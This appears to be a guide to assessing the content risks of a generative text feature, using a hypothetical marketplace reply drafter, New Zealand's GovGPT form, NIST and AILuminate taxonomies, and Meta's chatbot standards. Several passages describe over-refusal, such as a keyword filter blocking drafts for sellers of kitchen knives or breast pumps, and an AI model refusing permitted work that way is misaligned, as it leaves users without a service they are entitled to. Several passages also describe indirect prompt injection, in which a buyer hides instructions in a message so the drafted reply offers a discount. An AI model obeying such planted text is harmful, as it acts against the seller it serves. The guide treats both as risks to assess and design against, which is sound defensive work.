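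The part on adverse effects covers three kinds of use that are easy to confuse. A restricted use is one that the law or company policy limits. An unsupported use is foreseeable, but the team has not designed or tested the system for it, or advises against it. Misuse includes both deliberate abuse and honest mistakes. Microsoft illustrates the last two with an imaginary system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital so that staff can allocate beds. It would be an unsupported use if an insurer used the predictions to refuse payment for longer stays, and misuse if staff hacked the system to change nurses' shifts.

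A text feature can have a very long list of unsupported uses because people can write about anything. The team did not design the reply drafter to answer a message about a gas leak, but someone will eventually press the button in that conversation, even if the form lists the use as unsupported. For each such use, the team has to decide whether to hide the button, show a warning or make the feature handle the case properly.

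Known limitations are the conditions and inputs known to make a system perform badly. For a text feature, the best starting point is a list of the relevant information the model has no access to. The reply drafter has no access to the order record, so any sentence it writes about a payment is unsupported and may be wrong.

The question on failure covers false positives and false negatives, such as a filter that blocks a safe website or lets through a dangerous one. This wording does not suit a system that writes, so the team can instead ask what would happen if a draft were false, incomplete, insulting or blank, and who would suffer. On misuse, Microsoft suggests thinking like a hacker and imagining a very negative news story about the product. Both exercises should lead the team to consider the incoming message. The model reads this message, so a buyer could include instructions that make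 the seller's draft offer a discount.

Finally, the team copies every harm it has named into one table, with its first ideas for reducing each. A busy reviewer may read only this table, so any harm the team forgets to copy may get no further attention.

### What to ask a model supplier

The marketplace did not build the model, so it needs the supplier's help to answer some questions about it. According to Berrick, companies most often want to know how a supplier trained its model, what the model can and cannot do, whether the supplier tested it for bias, and what safeguards it has. Many find it hard to get answers. Some suppliers keep the information secret for commercial reasons. Others do not have it, because the training data is too large to examine closely or because nobody can fully explain the model's behaviour. Sometimes the supplier's contact is a salesperson who lacks the technical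 knowledge, or the supplier has bought the model from another company that told it little.

The companies in Berrick's study took part anonymously, and the study describes their experiences without exact numbers, so it is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. It also dates from 2024, and several companies said even then that suppliers had begun to share more information, partly through published "cards" that describe a model or system. Microsoft reported in 2026 that it had published 20 such cards for its applications and platforms since January of that year.

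Berrick recommends asking fewer questions, finding someone at the supplier who can answer them, and considering another supplier if necessary. To persuade suppliers to answer, one company suggested citing the legal obligations in its sector and the damage that secrecy could do to the supplier's reputation. The legal argument is likely to work better for a bank, whose regulators expect it to question its suppliers, than for a marketplace. Berrick doubts that the reputational argument always works, because many companies still had trouble getting answers. Berrick also found that companies may examine well-known suppliers less closely. This saves time, but a well-known supplier is no more likely than others to have tested its model for the company's particular use, such as handling complaints about lamps.

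For the reply drafter, a short list of questions would cover the main content risks.

| Question for the supplier | Why it matters | What to do without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| In which varieties of English and Spanish did you test the model, and what did you find? | A polite phrase in one country can be offensive in another | Ask native speakers from each country to judge a few hundred drafts |
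| What does the model do when it lacks a fact? | It may invent a refund or a delivery date | Write conversations with missing facts and count the inventions |
| What do your filters block, and can we adjust them? | A strict filter may remove a safety warning, and a loose one may let through an insult | Send borderline messages and record what comes back |
| Will you tell us before you change the model? | A new version can fail in new ways | Require notice in the contract, and repeat the tests regularly |
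| Do you keep our users' messages or train on them? | Private details could reach the supplier's staff or appear in other people's drafts | Do not send the messages, and look for another supplier |

The company can answer the first three questions by testing the model, because they concern how it behaves. It needs a written commitment from the supplier for the last two, because testing cannot show what the supplier plans to do next year or what it does with stored messages. The assessment should list any unanswered question as "unknown" and name the person responsible for it. If the team leaves the question out, a reviewer will probably assume that nobody saw a problem.

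### A completed form: New Zealand's GovGPT

One completed copy of Microsoft's template is public because someone requested it under New Zealand's freedom of information law. It covers GovGPT, a chatbot that answered questions about government support for small businesses. Callaghan Innovation, a government agency, built GovGPT in 2024 with Microsoft and the Whāriki Māori Business Network. Callaghan Innovation's *Official Information Act 1982 request for information related to the GovGPT project* (2024) records that the agency released five documents about the project that October, including the completed template, *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* (2024).

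GovGPT used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen collection of documents and a model then writes an answer from them. The collection came from only about ten websites, according to RNZ's *Government chatbot 'ringfenced' to specific websites* (2024).

The form listed one intended use, "Public information searching by New Zealanders", which covered anyone in the country who wanted answers from government websites. But according to a later section, the data would initially be limited mostly to information for small businesses. A parent asking about childcare support was therefore an intended user of a chatbot that probably lacked the relevant pages. It might have told her that it did not know, or it might have answered from a page about something else. Limiting the intended use to business owners would have required listing the parent's question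 as an unsupported use and deciding what the chatbot should do with it.

Two of the ratings in the GovGPT assessment are too low. The assessment rates the setting as "simple", although the template's example of a simple setting is a controlled research environment and GovGPT was to be on a public website where anyone could type anything. It also rates the task as moderately complex, although the template gives generating prose as an example of a complex task. It correctly selects the option with the least human supervision, since no official would read an answer before the user did. This lack of review makes it more important to rate the task and setting correctly.

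The answer about people who do not speak English contains the unfinished sentence "The tool provides the following languages - [INSERT]". Elsewhere the authors wrote that GovGPT supported all major languages but performed worse in those with less data or fewer speakers. They therefore knew about the risk, but the form does not list the languages, which anyone planning a test would need.

The completed form answers "no" to all three sensitive-use triggers. This is hard to reconcile with its sample question, "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?", and with the fact that users were expected to make decisions about themselves, their families and their businesses. The summary treats such decisions as outside the system's purpose because the system's answers are not advice, so nobody should rely on them alone. But an assessment also has to consider whether users are likely to do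 so anyway. It is also unclear what a "yes" would have changed. At Microsoft it leads to a review by a central office, and an agency that borrows the form has to appoint someone else to do this.

The final table of harms lists only biased information, although earlier answers had also mentioned incorrect or conflicting information and the possibility that people would use false outputs to defame others. *GovGPT Lightweight Solution Design* (2024), a design document written at about the same time, was also more confident than the form. It states that restricting the model to selected sources "ensures that we won't see false information presented as fact". Good sources make invention less likely, but a model can still misread a page or wrongly combine two rules. The team also chose not to limit the chatbot too much, so that its answers would be helpful. It decided not to store users' questions,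 to protect their privacy, but this made wrong answers harder to find later.

Outsiders cannot judge the most important part of the form, the table of stakeholders, benefits and harms, because the agency redacted it under a rule that lets officials express opinions freely. The table may have been thorough. The sign-off section and the date of the last update are blank in the released copy, which may have been a working draft.

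GovGPT was also a small experiment. Interest.co.nz's *Callaghan Innovation and Whāriki Māori Business Network develop GovGPT AI chatbot pilot* reports that it took less than two months and under a hundred hours of staff time to develop. The form names two reviewers who did not write it, one of them a lawyer. Callaghan Innovation warned users to verify any answer they planned to rely on, and officials later told Interest.co.nz that the pilot was always going to end after a few months. None of the released documents reports that GovGPT harmed anyone. A project this small did not need a long investigation, and two accurate pages would have been more useful than a long form with gaps. But correcting the ratings and adding the missing languages would have taken only minutes.

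### The reply drafter's description

The team building the hypothetical reply drafter can now complete its description of the feature. It has decided not to show the button in conversations about room rentals or jobs, so the life-opportunities trigger should not apply. Its usage figures are forecasts until the feature launches.

| Part of the description | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help people answer messages faster, and in a language they do not write well. At present they type replies themselves or use a separate translation app |
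| Intended use 1 | A buyer or seller answers a question about an item, its price or its collection, usually on a phone |
| Intended use 2 | A seller answers a complaint after a sale |
| What the model receives | The text of the conversation. It does not receive the order record, the seller's terms or any photographs |
| People affected | The user who presses the button, the person who receives the message, anyone the conversation mentions, and support staff who settle disputes. Users are 16 or older |
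| Places and languages | The UK, the EU and California. British and American English, and Spanish as people write it in Spain and Mexico |
| Expected use | 5,000,000 drafts a month, of which users send 30% unedited |
| Role of humans | The user must press send. Nobody else checks the draft |
| Task and setting | Both complex |
| Sensitive use | Yes, because a missing safety warning could lead to injury |
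| Restricted uses | Conversations about rooms to let or jobs, under company policy |
| Unsupported uses | Medical, legal or safety advice, and conversations in other languages |
| Known limitations | The model cannot check payments, deliveries or promises, and tends to copy the tone of earlier messages |
| Predictable failures | False promises, missing warnings and insults |
| Foreseeable misuse | Fraudsters write convincing messages in a language they do not speak. Buyers hide instructions in their messages to obtain a discount |
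| Unknown | Whether the supplier has tested the model in Mexican Spanish. The engineering lead must find out before development starts |

If the supplier does not answer the last question in time, the team can reasonably either pay Mexican Spanish speakers to judge a sample of drafts or launch in English first.

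## The content risks of a generative text feature

The team predicts in its description of the reply drafter that the tool could produce false promises, missing warnings and insults. The team identified these risks by imagining conversations about lamps and heaters, so its list probably has gaps. Comparing the list with a public taxonomy, which sorts possible harms into categories, can help find them.

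*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for AI developers, distinguishes risk taxonomies that list hazards, the interactions that create a risk, from those that list harms, the damage that follows. If a draft wrongly calls a massage device safe for someone with a pacemaker, the draft is a hazard and the buyer's injury is the harm. A team can test for hazards before launch, but it needs to think about harms to know which hazards matter.

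### Illegal, abusive and dangerous text

A language model writes what is likely to follow from the text it receives. When a buyer abroad politely asks a seller to label a £300 camera as a £20 gift to avoid import duty, the most likely reply is a friendly yes. If the model drafts that reply and the seller sends it, she has agreed in writing to customs fraud. Under *AILuminate*, a safety benchmark for chatbots (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a system may describe a crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" one.

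Hate and threats often come from the conversation, because the model tends to copy its tone. If a buyer mocks a seller's English, the model may draft a reply with a remark about the buyer's nationality or a threat to come round if the money doesn't arrive. Sexual content can appear the same way, such as when the model drafts a flirtatious reply to a flirtatious message about a dress.

A model can encourage self-harm by agreeing with someone in distress, and it can also fail to detect the distress. Suppose a seller writes that he is giving everything away because he won't need it after the weekend. The buyer presses the button and gets a cheerful draft suggesting collection on Saturday. A filter for mentions of suicide would find nothing in the draft. Open chatbots can do more direct damage. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that rates media for families, tested Meta's AI companions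 and found that they readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

Dangerous instructions are a risk even in a marketplace for household goods. For example, the buyer of a used e-bike might ask why the battery has stopped charging, and the draft might explain how to bypass the battery's protection circuit, which could start a fire. Ghosh and colleagues accept general information of the kind a search engine would return, unless the user shows malicious intent. They object when a system turns available information into a plan of action, as this draft would.

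### False statements and bad advice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word *confabulation* for false content that a model presents confidently. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) explains that such errors are a natural result of predicting the next word, since a likely sentence may be false. The definition also covers output that contradicts the material the model received.

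False statements about people can be defamatory. If a buyer asks whether another seller is reliable, the feature may draft a reply saying that the other seller was banned for selling fakes, because people often say such things about bad sellers. A seller who sends that reply damages a real person's reputation with an invented fact. NIST also warns that a model may generate a false claim that it is human. This risk is awkward to assess for the reply drafter, because a buyer who asks "Is this a bot?" is dealing with a human seller, but the model may have written the entire answer.

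Bad advice often comes in response to ordinary questions about an item. The feature might draft a reply that a massage device should be fine for a buyer with a pacemaker, or that a buyer with a faulty phone has no legal rights because it was a private sale, which may be wrong where he lives. It might also give financial advice, such as assuring a buyer that a watch will rise in value. The model was trained on many confident answers to such questions but has no information about the buyer's health, country or savings.

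### Stereotypes, personal data and copied text

When a model lacks a fact about someone, it tends to supply the most common association. Suppose a buyer who signs as Laura asks in Spanish about a drill. Many Spanish adjectives show gender, and the drafted reply may ask whether she is still *interesado* ("interested"), the masculine form. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls such problems representational harms, which include stereotyping people, demeaning them, and failing to recognise that they exist. One such draft is a small annoyance, but the same mistake in thousands of messages gives women the impression that they are not expected to buy tools.

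Models can disclose personal data. According to NIST, attackers have made models reveal sensitive details from their training data, and a model can also infer private facts by combining scattered information. For example, if a buyer asks why a seller is getting rid of a wedding dress and a cot, the model might draft a reply saying that she has separated from her husband, which could hurt her whether or not it is true.

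The reply drafter has an advantage here because it receives only the text of a single conversation, which both people have already read. Giving the model the order record to prevent false refunds would create another content risk, because a draft could then mention the buyer's home address or her other purchases.

Models also copy text they memorised during training. They are most likely to repeat passages that appeared many times in the training data, such as a publisher's blurb or song lyrics. If a buyer asks what a second-hand novel is about, the draft may reproduce a newspaper review. The risk is fairly low for the reply drafter because most replies are short, and higher for a feature that writes whole listings.

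### Manipulation, dependence and young users

Sales writing often creates urgency, and a model trained on it may do the same. For example, when a buyer hesitates over a lamp, the model may draft a reply saying that three other people want it, although nobody has given the model that information. The buyer then pays sooner than she otherwise would, and she and the seller may not realise that the model made up the other buyers.

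Emotional dependence requires repeated contact, so it is mainly a risk for chatbots and much less so for a button that drafts one reply. *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*, an article from the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, describes a study that followed nearly a thousand people. Emotional engagement with ChatGPT was rare, but people who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavier use may contribute to loneliness, or lonely people may turn to chatbots more often.

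Text can also be acceptable for an adult and unsuitable for a child. The flirtatious draft is far worse if the seller is 16. A draft that accepts an invitation to collect a games console from a stranger's flat at nine in the evening is also far worse if the buyer is a child, even though its wording is harmless. The model cannot allow for this unless the app flags that one of the users is a minor, or treats every user as a possible minor.

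### Harms that lists of banned topics miss

Checking text against a list of banned topics means examining only the output, but some failures are visible only when someone compares the output with something else, such as its source or what the user meant to say.

A summary can reverse the meaning of its source, as when "I can't do Tuesday unless my shift changes" becomes "Collection agreed for Tuesday". NIST gives the more serious example of a false summary of a patient's records, which could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. Apple's notification summaries made a similar error when they attributed false headlines to news organisations.

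A rewriting tool can change the writer's tone or position. A seller who types "I won't go below £40" and asks for something friendlier may get "I was hoping for around £40", which is polite but makes the price sound negotiable, so the buyer may offer £30. Shortening text can have the opposite effect and turn a request into an order.

NIST notes that models may also perform less well in languages other than English and in some dialects, and that people may wrongly trust them to work equally well for everyone. Smith and colleagues call the results quality-of-service harms, in which some users have to do extra work and others lose the benefit altogether. An overall error rate can hide the difference between languages. Suppose one draft in ten is in Spanish and the rest are in English, and 8% of the Spanish drafts contain an error compared with 2% of the English ones. The overall error rate is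 2.6%, close to the English figure, although Spanish drafts are four times as likely to contain an error.

Finally, a system may refuse a legitimate request. A filter that reacts to words such as "knife" or "breast" will block drafts for people who sell kitchen equipment or breast pumps. These sellers lose a feature that others have, probably without learning why. A refusal can do more harm when someone is in distress, and NIST cites research in which people reacted badly to unhelpful chatbot answers at such moments.

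### Two public taxonomies

NIST published its profile in July 2024 as a companion to its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It is for organisations in any sector and covers the whole life of a system, from design to retirement. Its 12 risks are:

- information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
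- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation, meaning output that is too uniform
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which includes poor vetting of suppliers

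Several of the risks NIST lists, such as environmental impacts, are not content risks. NIST left out speculative risks for which it saw no evidence at the time.

The non-profit MLCommons built AILuminate for a narrower purpose, to compare how general-purpose chatbots respond to prompts that invite harmful answers. The 12 hazard categories fall into three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. The nonphysical hazards are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The contextual hazards are specialised advice and sexual content, which a company can leave out if they do not matter for its product.

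AILuminate's main advantage for a product team is that every category describes both acceptable and unacceptable responses. NIST defines its risks and explains how they arise, but a person labelling drafts could not use its definition of "information integrity" to decide whether a particular sentence should pass.

AILuminate's precision comes with some large gaps. It has no category for bias, and Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards it does not cover. Its graders check whether advice on health, law, money or elections carries a disclaimer, "regardless of whether the response appears to be true". Its rules follow US cultural norms. The benchmark covers only a single prompt and response, a limit MLCommons still described in 2026. At that time it offered results in English and French and was working on other languages, but not Spanish.

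The reply drafter shows how much the choice of taxonomy matters.

| Failure of the reply drafter | Closest risk in NIST's profile | Result under AILuminate's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a refund that nobody offered | Confabulation | Acceptable. No category covers a false promise |
| Calls the buyer a time-waster | Dangerous, violent or hateful content, on a broad reading | Acceptable, because the insult does not concern a sensitive personal characteristic |
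| Fails to mention that the sparking heater is dangerous | None that fits well | Acceptable, unless the draft says the heater is safe |
| Makes more mistakes in Spanish | Harmful bias and homogenisation | Outside the scope |
| Refuses to help someone sell a kitchen knife | None that fits well | Acceptable |
| Obeys instructions that a buyer hid in a message | Information security | Depends on what the draft then says |

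A model could therefore earn the best possible grade on AILuminate and still produce all three failures that the team predicted. Ghosh and colleagues say that the benchmark's taxonomy was not designed to assess the risk of actual harm, so this is not a defect. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an earlier version, compares its taxonomy with 17 others and explains that a new one was necessary because the existing ones had gaps. A marketplace also needs its own list. It can use NIST's list as a reminder of subjects to consider, borrow AILuminate's definitions where they fit, and write its own entries for refunds and heaters.

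NIST's list may also change. In 2026, the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* stated that the agency was revising the main framework, but it listed no newer version of the generative AI profile. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), an online guide for risk managers, the White House has asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If NIST also removes them from the profile, the entries on bias and information integrity could shrink. The risks to Spanish speakers would stay the same, so a team should keep them in its assessment.

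### How the risks change with the type of feature

The same model creates different risks in different features, depending mostly on how much of the content the user provides and how much the model has to supply.

| Feature | What the model works from | Main content risks | Example in the marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The first words of a sentence | Offensive or stereotyped suggestions that nobody asked for, and words that users accept without reading | A seller types "I can refund" and the app adds "you in full" |
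| Rewriting | A complete message by the user | Changes in tone, lost conditions, and threats in more polite language | "I might take £40" becomes "I'll take £40" |
| Summarising | A longer text, often by other people | Reversed meaning, missing warnings, and hidden instructions in the source | The summary of a complaint leaves out the sparks |
| Answering from documents | A question and passages from a collection | Answers from the wrong page, invention where the documents are silent, and disclosure of restricted files | A help assistant gives a buyer in Spain the UK rules on returns |
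| Open conversation | Anything the user types, over many turns | Self-harm, dangerous instructions, bad advice, manipulation and dependence | A lonely user talks to the shopping assistant every night |

The reply drafter falls between rewriting and open conversation. Its output is short and practical, which limits the risk of dependence. But the user supplies no text, so the model has to infer what she wants to say as well as word it. If the team let her type a few words first, such as "no refund, ask for photo", the feature would be more like rewriting. The model would invent fewer promises, and the main concern would be whether the draft followed her instruction.

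### Ordinary use, misuse and hostile messages

Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, a guide for product teams, has separate sentence patterns for harm from intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. The distinction is useful because the same drafted sentence, such as an offer to refund half the price, can reach a buyer in different ways.

In ordinary use, the model makes up the offer, as it did with the false refund, without anyone doing anything wrong. In misuse, a fraudster runs the feature hundreds of times to write convincing refund offers that lead buyers to a fake payment page. In the third case, the buyer is the attacker and hides an instruction in her complaint that makes the model include the discount in its draft. NIST calls this *indirect prompt injection* because the attacker places the instruction in text the system will read, without needing direct access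 to the system.

A team that thinks only about malicious users will concentrate on refusals, which don't help the honest seller with a broken lamp. AILuminate's prompts represent malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom know simple ways around safeguards. The prompts therefore exclude expert attackers and most everyday requests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that every model tested became less safe under deliberate attack, including several rated "Good" or "Very Good" in standard use. A good result for one kind of use is therefore weak evidence about other kinds.

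### Why a team needs written content rules

People who label drafts as acceptable or not will disagree if their only instruction is that drafts should be "polite and accurate". One grader accepts "I've already told you the price" as firm, and another rejects it as rude. If the share of bad drafts then falls from 4% to 3%, the team cannot tell whether the model improved or a stricter grader was away.

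Written rules reduce this problem, especially if they include examples close to the line on both sides. An obvious slur teaches a grader little because everyone would have rejected it anyway. For the reply drafter, the rules might begin like this:

| Subject | Acceptable draft | Unacceptable draft |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | "I'm sorry it arrived broken. Could you send me a photo?" | "I'm sorry it arrived broken. You'll have your refund tonight", unless the seller has already promised this |
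| Safety | "Please unplug the heater and stop using it." | "Sorry about the sparks! Would 20% off help?" |
| Tone | "As I said, £40 is my final price." | "£40. Stop wasting my time." |
| Pressure | "Let me know if you'd like it." | "Three other people want it", unless the seller has said so |

Two of these rules depend on what the seller has already written, so graders need to see the conversation as well as the draft. AILuminate's graders also judge only the response, but use the prompt as context. Their guidance includes exceptions, which any set of rules will need. For example, a character in a story is allowed to encourage a robbery, and a history lesson is allowed to describe hateful views.

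The rules should also cover doubtful cases. Ghosh and colleagues tell graders to assume benign intent when a response is truly ambiguous, and to flag it for further review if they cannot decide. Meta took the opposite approach in 2026, when it began alerting parents whose teenagers appeared to be discussing suicide or self-harm with its chatbot. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), the company sends an alert even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. Both choices are reasonable, because a benchmark that counted every ambiguous answer as harmful would make cautious and careless models look alike, while a teenager could die if a warning about suicide is missed. Graders of the reply drafter can give a draft the benefit of the doubt on tone, but should mark it down if they have doubts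 about how it handles a sparking heater.

### Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards"

Detailed rules with examples can still be wrong. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in a story that Global News republished as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the document.

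The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's attractiveness, with an example about an eight-year-old. They prohibited chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but this limit did not cover teenagers aged 13 to 17. By contrast, AILuminate's category for child sexual exploitation covers everyone under 18.

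The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of protected characteristics, such as a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They also allowed chatbots to write a false article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, provided the chatbots added a disclaimer that it was untrue. A reader can delete the disclaimer before sharing the article. The reply drafter would have a similar weakness, because the buyer would not see any warning to the seller that a draft "may contain errors".

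Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling content differs from producing it. The standards may reflect Meta's long experience of deciding which users' posts to leave up, although Meta has not said so. A rule that tolerates an offensive post for the sake of free expression is much harder to defend when the company's own product wrote it. The document also stated that its rules did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" output. They set a minimum, so a response could meet them and still be something no company should want its product to write.

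Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. He said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and the company declined to provide the updated document.

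If the examples contradicted Meta's policies, the company had two sets of rules, and the people training its chatbots were working from the wrong one. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this, because a grader who followed the standards correctly would have marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable. More consistent grading would have made the results look better. The approvals did not prevent the problem either, though it is unclear whether the approvers read every example in such a long document. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, US Senator Markey called it "inexplicable" that the passage was included. Senator Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and final version in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, and said he intended to find out who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect.

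A team can guard against this by checking the rules before grading with them. For the reply drafter, the person who works with teenagers could read every example that involves a user under 18, and the lawyer every example about money. Both should ask whether they could defend the "acceptable" column to the people who would receive those messages. Publishing the rules would let outsiders check them too. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) said he understood why Meta had kept its document confidential, but he considered such documents among the best descriptions of how AI systems should behave and wanted companies to share more.

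Meta later changed much more than the wording of its guidelines. Reuters' *Meta curbs AI flirty chats, self-harm talk with teens* (2025) reported at the end of August that the company was training its systems to avoid flirting with minors or discussing self-harm with them, and had temporarily limited their access to some AI characters. Contractors later received revised guidelines, and Business Insider published an excerpt. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that the guidelines still sorted content into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so Meta had kept the format but changed which content it put in each category.

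In October 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced controls that would let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. Three months later, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). The suspension also applied to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software identified as probable teenagers. Those affected could still use the main Meta AI assistant, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. The parental alerts about self-harm followed in July 2026. In October, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that parents using the new controls in that app would see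 the topics their children had asked about, but not the conversations.

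## Finding harms before the feature is built

The team planning the reply drafter already expects false promises, missing warnings and insults, but has not worked out whom each failure could hurt, or how. To find out, it lists the people the feature could affect and writes down what it imagines each failure would do to each of them. It then checks other sources, such as records of past incidents, for harms it has missed.

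### Listing the people

The buyer did not fit neatly into Microsoft's stakeholder categories. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), a study of a tool for anticipating harms, counts anyone who feels a system's effects immediately as a direct stakeholder. This includes the buyer, because the draft affects her as soon as she reads it.

An easy way for the team to start the list is to follow one message. The seller presses the button, the buyer reads the reply, the conversation may mention a third person, and a support agent reads all of it if there is a dispute. The team can then ask who lives with these people, depends on them or competes with them. The sparking heater may be in a child's bedroom, for example, and sellers who write their own replies may look slow next to those who answer instantly.

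Teams often consider only the most obvious people a product could affect. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film recommendation system, whose developers tend to think of viewers and forget the producers whose income depends on which films it recommends. The paper also includes a story, generated by a language model, about the only employee who uses a building's accessible lift. Maintenance software detects that few people use the lift and delays its repairs, and the lift eventually breaks down and traps him for hours. A team that had listed only "employees" as the people affected would probably not have thought of him.

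The list should include people who might misuse the feature. Teams can be reluctant to include them. One participant in *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a privacy assessment tool, said they "don't really like assuming our user doing something pretty bad". The tool includes questions about who would benefit from each intended use and who would exploit each misuse. For the reply drafter, people who might misuse it include fraudsters and buyers who hide instructions in their messages.

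### Crossing people with failures

The team next draws a grid for each intended use, with the people in rows and the failures in columns. Buçinca and colleagues adapted this from the "ethical matrix", which researchers originally developed for thinking about biotechnology in food production. A draft can be false, incomplete, insulting or blank. With six groups of people and two intended uses, the reply drafter has 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cells. This is part of the grid for sellers who answer complaints:

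| Person | The draft is false | The draft is incomplete | The draft is insulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Owes a refund she never meant to offer | Forgets to ask for a photo and loses the dispute | Receives a penalty for words she did not write |
| Buyer | Waits for money that never comes | Keeps using a dangerous heater | Feels humiliated and stops using the app |
| Others in the buyer's home | Trust a heater that the draft called safe | Suffer burns in a fire | Probably no harm |
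| Support agent | Has to decide whether the promise binds the seller | Handles a dispute that a fuller reply would have prevented | Has to decide whom to blame |

Some cells will be empty, and the team should not invent harms to fill them. Other harms are easy to miss. If the feature returns a blank draft, for example, a seller who relies on it to write English may miss the deadline for answering a complaint.

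Buçinca and colleagues turned each cell into a short scene for people to complete. They addressed participants directly ("imagine you are" the person affected) because this wording seemed to engage people more in early trials. They also had to specify what people did with the system's output, because participants otherwise described ways to misuse the system instead of the consequences of its errors. A scene for the reply drafter might read: "Imagine you are the buyer. The seller has sent you a draft without reading it, and it promises a refund tonight. What happens to you this week?"

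Frequency can also change the kind of harm. One false promise costs one buyer money, but after hundreds of them, buyers learn to distrust every promise on the app, which hurts honest sellers who never use the button.

### Writing each harm down

A harm statement should name the situation, the output, the person harmed and the consequence. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked participants for only the last two, who might suffer and how. Those are enough to start a discussion, but another person would also need the situation and the output to recreate the problem and test for it.

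| Entry | Harm statement |
|---|---|
| Good | When a buyer reports a broken lamp and the seller has offered nothing, the draft promises a refund tonight, so the buyer waits and misses the deadline for opening a dispute. |
| Good | When a buyer reports that a heater is sparking, the draft offers a discount without telling her to unplug it, so she keeps using it and someone in her home suffers burns. |
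| Good | When a stranger invites a 16-year-old buyer to collect a console from his flat at night, the draft accepts, so the buyer goes there alone and the stranger assaults him. |
| Useless | Inaccurate or inappropriate content could harm users and reduce trust. |

The last entry is true of almost any product that generates text, so it gives the team nothing to design against. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) told participants assessing a companion chatbot that "mental health" was too vague, whereas "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough for a developer to act on. A team can check a statement by asking a colleague who has never seen the feature to write a conversation in which the harm would occur. If the colleague cannot write one, the statement needs more detail.

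### Where to look for harms

The grid depends on what the people filling it in already know. Other sources can correct this, though each has its own gaps.

| Source | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Team workshop | Failures that follow from the design, and effects that build up over time | Harms outside the team's own experience |
| Affected people and outside experts | Consequences, local meanings of words, and workarounds that people already use | Technical failures they have no reason to expect |
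| Incident records | Failures that have really happened, including unlikely ones | Minor harms and cases that nobody reported |
| Complaints about similar products | Common irritations and disputes | People who leave without complaining, or never learn the cause |
| Early prototype | The model's actual mistakes and wording | What happens after someone sends the message |
| Language model | Many possibilities quickly, including some in unfamiliar fields | Details of this product, unless the team supplies them |

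Workshops go better with some structure. Govers and colleagues used two methods, and both produced clearly better results than a blank sheet. In a Futures Wheel, people write the product in the middle of a sheet and its immediate effects around it, then ask what each effect would lead to. In Empathy Mapping, they choose one person and write down what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. The researchers aimed for four to seven people per workshop, because smaller groups have fewer ideas and people in larger groups spend too long waiting to speak.

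Consulting affected people works better with examples. Most buyers could say what they would do after receiving a particular reply, but few could answer "What risks do you see in generative AI?" The team might show ten invented conversations to Spanish-speaking sellers, disabled buyers and 16-year-olds, pay them for their time, and ask about the last time a message on the app caused trouble. An electrician could explain what to do about a sparking heater, and a consumer lawyer could say which deadlines a buyer might miss. Six interviews are enough to discover a harm but too few to estimate how common it is.

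The marketplace has not launched the feature yet, so the team has to infer possible harms from related complaints. The team can read old disputes about messages that people wrote themselves, and reviews of similar tools in other apps. If many of the old disputes are about refund dates, the team knows that a false date in a draft would matter.

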